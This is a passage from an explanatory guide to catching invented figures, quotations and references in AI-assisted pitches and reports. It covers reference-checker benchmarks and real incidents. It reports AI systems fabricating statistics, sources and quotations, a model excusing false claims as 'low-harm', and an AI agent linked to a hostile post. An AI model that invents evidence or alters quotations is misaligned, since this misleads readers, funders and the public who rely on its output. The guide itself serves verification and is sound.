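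A draft with no blanks is a warning sign when the evidence has obvious gaps. The director can test the assistant by asking for a sentence about the learners' test results, which don't exist. If it makes up results, it shouldn't draft the rest of the pitch. If a draft is mostly bracketed blanks, the charity needs more evidence or a more modest argument.

### AI Realtor

Evidence, mainly from property listings, suggests that a pitch restricted to three facts can compete with a livelier one, though a client may reasonably worry that it will lose. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, describes AI Realtor, a system that uses three modules to write listings from each home's data sheet.

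The grounding module selects the selling points that a home can support. A data sheet contains plain attributes such as price and floor area, while a listing needs selling points such as "bright room". Yang and co-workers had a language model organise the selling points found in a large set of listings, and a few people checked the result. The model then used each home's data sheet and a realtor's description to mark which selling points applied. A neural network trained on these labels gives each selling point a score between 0 and 1 for a given home, and the module keeps those that score at least 0.5.

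The personalisation module adjusts the selection to the buyer, who first rates how much each selling point matters. It picks those for which

s + c(r − r₀) ≥ 0.5

where r is the buyer's rating, r₀ is a baseline rating and c sets how much the buyer's taste counts.

The marketing module retrieves ten similar listings and picks out supported selling points on which the home ranks near the top. GPT-4o then writes the listing from the home's attributes and these selling points, so the text can mention, for instance, that so much storage is rare at the price.

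About 100 Illinois residents who knew Chicago's housing market compared ten pairs of descriptions each, without knowing who or what had written them. AI Realtor won 70% of its comparisons with professional realtors. The team also calculated Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a higher number means more wins against stronger opponents:

| Author of the listing | Elo rating |
|---|---|
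| Professional realtors | 947 |
| GPT-4o, given all the attributes | 1052 |
| AI Realtor, grounding module only | 1151 |
| AI Realtor, all three modules | 1318 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a 371-point lead implies a win rate of about 89%. The 70% figure is safer to quote because it comes from people's actual choices.

The full system also had an unfair advantage, because it knew what each buyer wanted while the realtors were writing for everyone. The version with only the grounding module is a fairer comparison, and it still outscored both the realtors and plain GPT-4o. Fluent prose doesn't explain the result either, because the full system beat the realtors' descriptions by 254 to 51, with 31 ties, even after GPT-4o had polished them.

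### What its fact check measured

To test accuracy, GPT-4o compared each description with the data sheet. Some attributes, such as the number of bathrooms, had to be exactly right. Others, such as the address, could earn partial marks. The score was

accuracy = total marks for the attributes mentioned ÷ number of attributes mentioned

AI Realtor did better than the realtors on the exact attributes and about as well on the others. Human checkers reached the same overall result. Some of the realtors' errors were mild, such as describing a home as having "nearly 2,000" square feet, with the true figure of 1,828 in brackets.

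The formula catches distortions of supplied facts but not invented facts, because it ignores any claim about something missing from the data sheet. AI Realtor described one flat in Lincoln Park as "a sound investment" in a "safe, walkable community", and a listing could make any number of such claims without lowering its score. Tollbridge's pitch could likewise report the 31 finishers, the £2,480 and the waiting list correctly, add that learners became 31% better at spotting an invented source, and still score 100%. AI Realtor is therefore good evidence that readers can prefer a text that reports its supplied facts accurately, but much weaker evidence that the text contained nothing beyond those facts.

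Even the grounding module only predicts whether a selling point, such as a bright room, fits a home with the given attributes. It doesn't establish that the room is bright. Its predictions matched the labels 69% of the time, but those labels came partly from realtors' own descriptions, and many are matters of taste on which people also disagree. A charity would be doing the same thing if it claimed good results because charities of its size usually have them.

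The personalisation formula, as written, also lets a buyer's wishes make up for weak evidence. If c were 0.1 and the baseline rating 3, a selling point that the buyer rated 5 would need a score of only 0.3. In a pitch, this would mean claiming stronger results because the funder cares about results. Tollbridge can tailor its pitch more safely by choosing which supported claims go first while holding them all to the same standard of evidence.

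Property is also an easy case because every home comes with a data sheet, while most small charities have never measured what funders most want to know. And the experiment had no version in which the AI was free to invent details, so it can't show how much honesty reduces persuasion. Yang cites a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues which found that fabricated content is often more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage, but their test was weak, so a client should allow for the possibility that an honest pitch is slightly less persuasive.

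Accurate numbers can also put readers off if their meaning is unclear. One participant read that a flat was "among the top 2% for amenities in Chicago" and commented, "What does that even mean. That is nonsense." Tollbridge's figure of £80 for each person who finished is less impressive, but a funder will understand it.

### Argument first, style afterwards

It's safer to ask first for a plain version than to ask for a polished, persuasive page in one go, as most people do. The plain version has one sentence per claim, with the matching row of the claim list in brackets. Once someone at the charity has approved it, the user can ask the assistant to improve the prose without adding facts.

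AI Realtor gives this some support, since it chose its selling points before writing and easily beat text that had only been polished. But it wrote each listing in a single pass, so the experiment didn't test a separate round of polishing. The same project also found that a model trained on realtors' own descriptions made more factual errors than AI Realtor, apparently because it had picked up their habit of using numbers loosely. Pasting in an old pitch and asking for the same tone is much milder than training, but a client who does it should check that the old pitch's figures don't end up in the new draft.

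Comparing the polished draft with the plain one shows whether the polishing added or exaggerated any claims. Every number, name and quotation in the polished draft should also appear in the plain one, which takes a minute to confirm. Exaggerated wording takes longer to find. For example, "finished the course" may have become "mastered the course", and "waiting for a place" may have become "desperate for help". The comparison has to be repeated whenever someone asks the assistant to make the pitch stronger.

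### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents allow one-sided writing. Do they also allow invented statistics?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written at a user's request is performative, so Claude isn't lying when it writes one it disagrees with, though it might add a caveat. This is sensible for opinions, since Tollbridge's director knows that the pitch's enthusiasm for evening classes isn't Claude's considered view.

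The 31% figure fails the same test. The director doesn't know that the model made it up and will take it as information. It works like a sincere assertion from Claude to the director, and nothing supports it. The constitution also asks Claude to acknowledge when it lacks knowledge, which Claude can do by leaving a blank for the figure.

If the director had asked for a made-up figure, both of them would know it was false, so Claude would still be honest. But the funder wouldn't know, and Anthropic treats misleading the funder as a question of harm rather than of Claude's honesty. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive artifacts, and its examples of artifacts include essays and summaries. It also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, such as adding a false number when the director asked only for a persuasive pitch.

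The most natural reading is therefore that the allowance covers advocacy but not invented evidence. This is an inference from general rules, and a model could interpret them more loosely. The constitution permits Claude to say false things when a user asks it to play a role, and a model might treat the whole pitch, including its numbers, as a role. The rule about harm also depends on judgment, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has already excused false claims about aliens as "low-harm".

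OpenAI's rules lead to much the same conclusion. The *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells the assistant to focus on factual accuracy by default, but not to impose "an objective point of view" on roleplay or creative work. A pitch might count as creative work, but the exception is about point of view, and whether 43% of school leavers shared a false story is a question of fact. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis. Winning a grant is the user's agenda, so that rule doesn't rule out a pitch.

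OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 18, 2026 revision of the Spec that clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The claim in the director's first brief that the classes work is one such premise.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly". When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec in March 2026, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That average covers many unrelated rules, so it doesn't measure how often the models invent figures, but models with that score could still invent many.

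A client can add this line to the brief: "The funder will read every figure in this pitch as fact." The line is untested, but it makes treating the numbers as part of a performance hard for a model.

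## How to check a draft's figures and references

A careful brief makes invention less likely, but somebody still has to check the draft before it goes out. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong with a claim. The quickest come first, and a claim that fails one needs no further checking:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the work that the draft describes?
3. Does the passage say this?
4. Does the number still have its unit, date and population?
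5. If the result is the organisation's own, where is the data?

Software is useful for the first two questions, less reliable for the third and little help with the fifth.

### The five questions on the charity's pitch

The editor first has to divide the draft into claims. Tollbridge's sentence about Hensley and Okoro makes several: that a trial took place, that it dates from 2021, that learners took six classes and that the effect lasted five years. Underlining every number, name, date and quotation finds most claims, and looking for verbs such as "protect" and "halves" finds the rest. A claim missed at this stage never gets checked, whether a person or software divides the text. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that audits legal answers claim by claim, and acknowledges that its human reviewers could not detect claims the software had dropped when it split up the text.

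After asking the first question, the checker cuts two sentences from the pitch. The 43% figure has no source to look up, and the assistant may invent a survey to support it if asked for one. A search for Hensley and Okoro's trial finds neither the paper nor the journal. Small evaluations are often missing from catalogues, but if nobody can produce the document, the checker cuts the claim.

The Walters and Wilder reference passes on the first question because the paper is real. For the second, the editor compares the author names, title, year and journal with the publisher's page and reads the abstract. This catches references that combine parts of real ones. It also catches the claim about librarians, because the abstract is about chatbots.

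To answer the third question, the editor opens the document and finds the passage. For a quotation, the editor can search for the exact words. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an error from a real court filing. The filing accurately cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but the sentence it quotes about lawyers' duty to supervise appears nowhere in the opinion. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of how well language models back up clinical claims, also puts the mechanical checks first. A program looks for a citation and then for the quoted words in the source, before a model judges whether the words support the claim.

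Suppose the director revises the librarian sentence to read "Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references AI assistants supply are fake." This is still wrong, because the figure is for GPT-3.5 in 2023, not for AI assistants in general. A hurried reader might miss the error because Walters and Wilder did report 55%, but asking the fourth question exposes it. Units also need checking, since "31% better" could mean that an average test score rose from 50 to 65.5 or from 50 to 81.

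The editor has to ask the charity for the evidence behind the last two sentences of the pitch. The 31% figure would need score sheets, a count of the learners who took both tests and a calculation that someone else can repeat, but Tollbridge has only an attendance register. Dana's quotation would need interview notes or a recording, and there are none. Even a documented result can mislead, because the learners who took the second test may have been the keenest.

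All five sentences are now out of the draft, and the whole job probably took less than an hour. Checking a report with 80 references takes much longer, so people turn to software.

### Looking a reference up

The simplest tools are free catalogues. Crossref holds the records that publishers submit when they register a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. OpenAlex covers a wider range of scholarly work, and PubMed covers biomedicine. An editor can search for the DOI, or for the title if there is no DOI, and compare the record with the reference.

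The most detailed test of such checks is *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark of 2,526 references, 1,036 genuine and 1,490 faulty. The genuine ones are mostly papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, taken from DBLP, a computer-science bibliography. The researchers confirmed that each title appeared in at least two databases and that any DOI worked.

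Most of the faulty references were genuine ones that had been altered, for instance by changing a word or two of the title or swapping in another paper's authors. Language models, mainly GPT-5.1, made up others, and about 12% of those were discarded because the model had reproduced a real paper. Some were written by hand to defeat particular checks, and the rest came from published papers in which audits had found fakes.

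Checking only whether the DOI works is a quick but weak test. It caught 22% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. Fewer than half of the genuine references had a DOI, and a working DOI can belong to a different paper.

Searching by title raises the question of what to conclude when a database has no record. Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every reference and compared three rules:

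| Flag the reference if... | Faulty references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any one database lacks it | 84% | 73% |
| fewer than half of the databases have it | 42% | 20% |
| all three databases lack it | 25% | 5% |

No database covers everything, so a record missing from one is little evidence that a source is invented. New preprints can take weeks or months to reach Crossref and OpenAlex. A failed connection can also look like a missing record. During the tests, a fourth database, Semantic Scholar, returned errors to every request, and a program that treated errors as missing records would have counted them as evidence of fakery.

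The last rule catches only a quarter of the faulty references because most of them use a real paper's title or one close to it. Comparing the other details too catches more. The researchers' program, bibtex-updater, flags a reference if no database has it or if a record contradicts it. It caught 82% and wrongly flagged 5%. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

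Many of these faulty references cite a real paper with a wrong detail, such as the conference. An editor would correct a reference like that, but delete a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of tools depends on whether a real paper cited with a wrong detail counts as a hallucination, and publishers haven't agreed on whether it does.

### Why some models call real papers fake

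Kim and colleagues also asked twelve language models to judge the references from memory, without any search. They then repeated the test with 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. The last two columns give the false positive rate, the share of genuine references that a model wrongly flagged:

| Model | Faulty references caught | Genuine 2021–23 references flagged | Genuine 2024–25 references flagged |
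|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 13% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 15% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 41% |
| Mistral Large | 72% | 25% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 53% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86% | 55% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 62% | 86% |
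| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 76% |

Eight of the twelve models flagged more than half of the genuine recent papers. A model without search can check a reference only against what it retained from training, and these eight tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, flagged 56% of the genuine papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose training data end eleven months later, flagged 28% and 57%, respectively.

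Newer training data can't fully explain the two Claude models' low rates, because Qwen3-235B's data run to June 2025 and it still flagged 81%. The Claude models may have memorized many of the papers, or they may be less likely to call an unfamiliar paper fake. To test this, the researchers gave each model the titles of 150 recent papers and asked for the authors. Opus 4.7 could name them for only 29% of the papers but accepted 84% of the rest, which suggests that its low rate comes mostly from caution. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 87% of the papers whose authors it could name and 50% of the others, so memory probably helped it more. Kim and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and a model may have seen a paper in training without being able to name its authors.

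Reminding models that their knowledge has a cutoff date helps some of them check references but makes others too uncertain to be useful. With the reminder, GPT-5.1 stopped flagging genuine recent papers as fake, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent references and 53% of the old ones. Sonnet 4.6 flagged genuine recent papers as fake half as often with the reminder, and it answered "uncertain" for 49% of the recent references and only 9% of the old ones.

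Connecting a model to databases can also lead it to flag genuine references. GPT-5.1 with access to several databases caught 97% of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. It worked better to run bibtex-updater first and give the model only the references that the program couldn't settle, roughly a fifth of the total. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones, though this is also an upper limit because it relies on the researchers' own program.

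Accuracy figures for hosted models go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. The Claude rows in the table are from May 2026. When the researchers repeated the first test in September with the same prompt, Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the faulty references, up from 75%, and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones, up from 7%.

### A commercial checker and its own figures

Commercial checkers combine these methods. One of the best known is GPTZero's, which flagged a KPMG report. *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, written for the company by Shmatko and Esau, explains that the software searches its own database, outside catalogues and the web. It then compares six details of each reference with the closest matches and sorts the reference into one of five classes, including "fake", "unsure" and "exist with minor issues". It classes a reference as fake if the author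 list or title doesn't match, but not if only the year is wrong.

GPTZero reports that its checker identified 49 of the 52 fakes (94.2%) in a set of difficult references and called 2 of 419 genuine references fake. Shmatko and Esau sensibly warn that the scan "is not an oracle". But they also write that if a text contains fake citations "the system will find them", although it missed three of the 52 in their own test.

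GPTZero's checker did much worse in an outside test. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two collections of references. In the first, which mixed genuine references with deliberately altered ones, it caught 72.4% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 623 of 3,586 genuine references (17%). In the second, taken from real manuscripts and scholarly records, it caught the same share of fakes but wrongly flagged 1,358 of 2,889 genuine references (47%).

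Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Shi and colleagues count a reference as fake if an important detail such as the journal is wrong, while GPTZero may class it as real with minor issues. That would explain some of the fakes GPTZero missed, but not the genuine references it flagged. In GPTZero's own clean set, the false alarm rate would be only 7% even if every reference it failed to match fully counted as a false alarm.

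The outside test has its own problems. Shi and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, which came out best overall in both tests. The results also vary oddly between the two collections, with GPT-5.2 flagging none of the genuine references in the first and 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. References copied from real manuscripts are often incomplete or badly formatted, which may be why both GPT-5.2 and GPTZero performed poorly on them. The checker's real false positive rate probably depends heavily on how complete and well formatted the references are. An editor can estimate this rate roughly by running the checker on a bibliography they already know to be sound.

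### Ten fakes in a thousand references

A tool with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 1,000 references include 10 fakes, and a tool catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine references. It will flag 9 fakes and about 50 of the 990 genuine references, so only about 15% of its flags will be right.

In general, if s is the share of references that are fake, d the share of fakes that the tool catches and f its false positive rate, then

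share of flags that are right = d × s ÷ (d × s + f × (1 − s))

The same thousand references would give these results at the rates reported for particular tools:

| Tool and source of the rates | Fakes caught, out of 10 | Genuine references flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, the company's own figures | 9 | 5 |
| GPTZero, outside test with altered references | 7 | 172 |
| GPTZero, outside test with real-world references | 7 | 465 |
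| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory, September run | 9 | 152 |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 8 | 407 |
| bibtex-updater, its developers' figures | 8 | 50 |

The tools differ far more in how many false alarms they raise than in how many fakes they catch. False alarms matter a great deal to a conference or journal that screens thousands of papers, because each flag is in effect an accusation against a named author. Kim and colleagues recommend using a flag only as a reason for a person to check.

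An editor checking one pitch has an easier problem. A 5% false positive rate would produce less than one false alarm, on average, in 12 references, and looking up a genuine paper takes a few minutes. Fakes are also more common in an unchecked draft than in a finished paper. If 100 of the 1,000 references were fake, the tool in the example would produce 90 correct flags and about 45 false ones. But a model that flags three-quarters of recent papers is useless, because it would flag about 9 of 12 genuine recent references.

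If the tool doesn't flag a reference, the cited work probably exists. In the example, only one of about 940 unflagged references is fake. But a work that exists may still not support the claim it is cited for.

### Comparing a claim with its source

GPTZero's *Citation Checker* page advertises that the product also finds poorly supported claims, which would answer the third question, but the accuracy figures in the technical report cover only whether references are real.

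*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements made by GPT-4o with web search. It also cites work by van Dort and Heuss showing that whether a model attaches a citation to a statement is separate from whether the statement came from that source. A link after a statement is therefore weak evidence that the assistant took the statement from the linked source.

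Any assistant with search can attempt this comparison, but models often mistake a source on the right topic for one that supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The link works and the textbook covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. When six AI judges disagreed about a source's relevance, the source was most often like this one, on the right subject but at odds with the claim.

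Verma measured how often this confusion lets errors through. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and made some of them wrong, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number. Fourteen model configurations received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page, and had to decide whether the source supported the point.

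The models detected 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. If a citation gave the wrong page of the right case, they detected the error only 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. These errors were harder to detect because the text on the wrong page still concerned the right dispute and used the right vocabulary.

Stricter models also produced more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but flagged 35% of the sound citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%. Telling the models to check that the cited page supported the point helped them catch more errors but also raised the rate of false alarms. Legal analysts agreed with the study's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the wrong pages may have supported the point by accident, but that doesn't explain most of the misses.

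These are legal citations with errors that Verma created artificially, so the percentages may not apply to a pitch, but the same confusion probably occurs there. A real paper about media-literacy classes could easily seem to support almost any claim about what the classes achieve.

Verdicts are even less reliable when they use finer categories. In *GANDR*, a model that sorted claims into four categories of support matched two law-trained reviewers only 45.8% of the time, while the reviewers matched each other 88.5% of the time. The model and the reviewers often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed about the category. An editor can therefore take such a tool's warnings seriously without relying on the categories it assigns.

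Models may do better with narrower questions. In another study cited in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy. An editor could therefore attach a paper and ask how old the participants were, how many took part and what the researchers measured, rather than whether the paper supports a claim about school leavers. The assistant should quote the sentence behind each answer so that the editor can search for it in the document. This procedure is untested, but it lets the editor see the evidence and make the final comparison with the claim.

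### Asking a chatbot whether the draft is right

Asking a chatbot without search whether the finished pitch is accurate gives only weak evidence. The chatbot has no access to Tollbridge's records, so it can judge the 31% only by whether it sounds plausible, and the figure is in the draft because it sounds plausible.

Supporting detail can also mislead a model. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The models mostly rejected the bare claims, but adding fabricated evidence raised the ratings by 93.0% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91. The researchers had refined this evidence to be convincing, so an ordinary draft should have a smaller effect. But a pitch that supports a false claim with an invented trial has the same structure.

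Wording alone has a smaller effect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade incorrect maths solutions with and without persuasive language. The persuasive language raised average scores by up to 8%. Larger models were not much more resistant, and instructions designed to counter the effect only partly worked. These are older models, and an 8% change in a score wouldn't often turn a rejection into an approval, but a model with this weakness is still poorly suited to judging a persuasive pitch.

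Models reject genuine references they don't recognise, but they can also accept false claims that come with plausible evidence. In Kim and colleagues' tests, rephrasing the prompt changed the same model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so "Is this accurate?" and "Which of these are fake?" may get different answers about the same draft.

Asking the chatbot to search first is better, provided it actually searches. Shi and colleagues found that models with web access didn't reliably search even when told to, and that it was hard to tell where their evidence came from. The editor should therefore ask for links and open them. A chatbot without search can still help by listing every checkable claim in the draft, since that doesn't require judging whether the claims are true.

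### Detecting AI writing is a different task

Some organisations run drafts through a detector that estimates whether AI wrote the text. GPTZero also sells one and reports that it is about 99% accurate, which is again the vendor's own figure. Even a perfect detector wouldn't help answer any of the five questions, because both people and AI assistants report some true figures and invent others.

Research on related kinds of detection doesn't fill the gap. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models could tell persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones, using human writing and a collection of AI-written texts called Persuaficial. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of persuasive texts that a model finds with the share of its flags that are right. Compared with human writing, scores were 9.75%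 higher when an AI had written a persuasive text freely from a short summary, but 20.42% lower when it had rewritten a text to make the persuasion subtle. Even accurate detection of persuasion wouldn't show whether a figure is invented. A persuasive sentence can be true, and "43% of school leavers shared a false health story" contains no obvious rhetoric, even if the figure is invented.

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to distinguish real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. The models tended to label reviews as real. The reviews were short and the models were general-purpose, so a specialised detector may well do better. The study didn't check whether the products were as good as the reviews said.

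An AI assistant could draft a pitch for Tollbridge that reports the 31 finishers, the £2,480 cost and the waiting list, all copied correctly from the charity's files. The director could write another that claims, without evidence, that learners became 31% better at spotting an invented source. A perfect AI detector would flag only the first pitch, because it detects whether AI wrote the text, not whether the figures are correct.

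## How invented figures reached print

Anyone who opened the cited source, or searched it for the quoted words, would have found most of the errors in the cases below. The texts still reached the public, from a technology site, a book publisher, consulting firms, government departments, an academic journal and many law offices.

The evidence that AI was involved is stronger in some cases than in others. Two journalists and a book author have admitted using it and explained how. The consultancy and government reports contain incorrect references, but the link to AI is mostly inferred from the type of mistake. Nearly all the documented errors are false quotations, references or descriptions of real organisations, because outsiders can check those.

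### Quotations that changed before publication

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer who became the target of a hostile post after rejecting a code change from an apparent AI agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. Shambaugh announced that he had never said or written them and had never spoken to Ars Technica. Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took responsibility and explained that, while ill and in a hurry, he had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of its actual words.

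The blog was public, so anyone at the site could have searched it for the quoted sentences. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) mentions that the site already had a rule against publishing unlabelled AI material, but such a rule helps only if somebody notices that the material came from an AI. Edwards said that he and his co-author, Kyle Orland, had written the article themselves. Orland said that he had always followed the rule to the best of his knowledge. Most people who share a byline assume that a colleague's quotations were copied from the source, and they rarely check.

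The site withdrew the article the same day, reviewed its recent work and found no other problems. It later fired Edwards, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published*, an AI-written summary.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, was a fellow on journalism and society at the media group Mediahuis when he wrote about a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*. *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a column in the *Review* by one of the people he misquoted, describes what happened. Vandermeersch quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists, but a Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, could not find the quotations anywhere. Van den Bos went on to find fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter, and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

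Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarise reports and worked from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He admitted putting words into people's mouths and said he should have presented them as paraphrases. The columnist searched for the quoted comment about "immersive knowledge", found nothing resembling it, and argues that it could not be a paraphrase because the remark was never made.

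His account shows that he used AI, but not which of the false sentences an AI wrote. He also said that some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation of people's words, and *CJR* describes them as AI-generated "or otherwise fabricated". In either case, he worked from the summary and did not check the quotations against the report. Tollbridge's director could make the same mistake by having an assistant summarise interview notes and then quoting a learner from the summary.

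Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* had far more editing than either article. Five days after it came out in May 2026, *New York Times* reporter Ben Mullin asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later the newspaper ran a front-page story about AI-invented quotations in the book. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that 26 quotations failed checking. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it. Organisers cancelled events, and a podcast dropped an interview it had already recorded. Rosenbaum has since corrected the Swisher quotation in a new edition.

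The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and its acknowledgements disclosed the use of AI. Rosenbaum says AI helped organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. Obvious mistakes, such as dead links and false DOIs, were easy to catch, but some that read smoothly reached print. Rosenbaum accepts responsibility for missing them.

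This is the author's own explanation, and a bad note or a faulty memory can also ruin a quotation, so AI may not account for all 26. But the explanation is plausible, and it means that extra rounds of editing can do harm. Suppose an AI polishes a manuscript in each of five rounds, and each time has a 1% chance of altering any given quotation. The chance that a quotation changes at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

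In a book with 300 quotations, that would come to about 15 altered ones, even if somebody had checked them all before the first round. The 1% and the 300 are invented for the example. An early check can't catch errors introduced later, so the quotations have to be checked after the final edit.

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found Grammarly among the tools named in court cases about hallucinated material, and warns that even innocent uses such as automated proofreading carry some risk. Grammarly can also draft and rewrite text, so these cases don't show that correcting spelling ever produced an invented precedent. The possible risk is still a good reason to search for every quotation again in the final proof, even after using only proofreading software.

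Rosenbaum also asked ChatGPT to explain OpenAI's position on truth and quoted the reply in the essay. Rosenbaum may have quoted ChatGPT accurately, but its reply is poor evidence of what OpenAI thinks. A statement from the company would have been a better source.

### References nobody opened

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and "agentic" AI, meaning software that takes actions for people. Its case studies described how companies in various countries were using it. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked the 45 references behind these case studies. Only five accurately identified a real source, while 28 seemed to point to a real source but got its title, author or date wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace.

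GPTZero also compared 33 of the sources with the claims they were meant to support:

| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty but traceable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The numbers are small, but the accurate references were no safer to rely on than the faulty ones. An editor who corrected every title and date would still have left the most serious errors in the report.

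Some of the report's claims differ widely from the sources. The report cited a page about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the agents on the page are human. Its source for a passage about AI travel recommendations on a Japanese railway seems to be a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. A third case study said that the Austrian electricity company Verbund had AI agents that manage household appliances. The nearest source says that Verbund's investment arm had put money into a Swedish start-up, whose product isn't for households.

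Anyone who checked the sources would have seen these errors within minutes. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG read the sources, and that someone had asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI in each market. Anyone who makes such a request assumes that the evidence exists, as the Tollbridge director did in the first brief.

No one has yet proven that an AI wrote the case studies. GPTZero, which sells the software that flagged the references, bases its view on the consistency of the errors and on its own AI detector. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

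The falsehoods themselves are much better confirmed. According to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*, the *Financial Times* contacted organisations named in KPMG's report. The bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said its case study was "not accurate", and Transport for London called its own "misleading". A spokesperson for NHS Greater Manchester said the text didn't really match the press release it seemed to come from. KPMG took the report down while it reviewed how the text had been produced, and said it takes accuracy seriously.

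By then the report had been online for more than seven months. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. An assistant with web search can therefore repeat KPMG's mistakes to someone who asks for examples of agentic AI, with a real link to a well-known firm.

The other three "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms have had similar trouble. EY withdrew a report on loyalty schemes a month before KPMG withdrew its own, after researchers alleged that EY's report contained made-up data and references. In August, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported that several PwC publications from 2024 to 2026 contained fabricated citations believed to be AI-generated.

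Deloitte agreed to refund part of its $290,000 fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented sources. Its Australian firm had written the 237-page report for the employment department, which published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, told the media that the report was full of fabricated references. *Fortune* (2025) reports that they included nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The department posted a corrected version in October and said Deloitte had confirmed that some of the references were wrong. *Fortune* described the errors as allegedly AI-generated. Searching the judgment for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotation.

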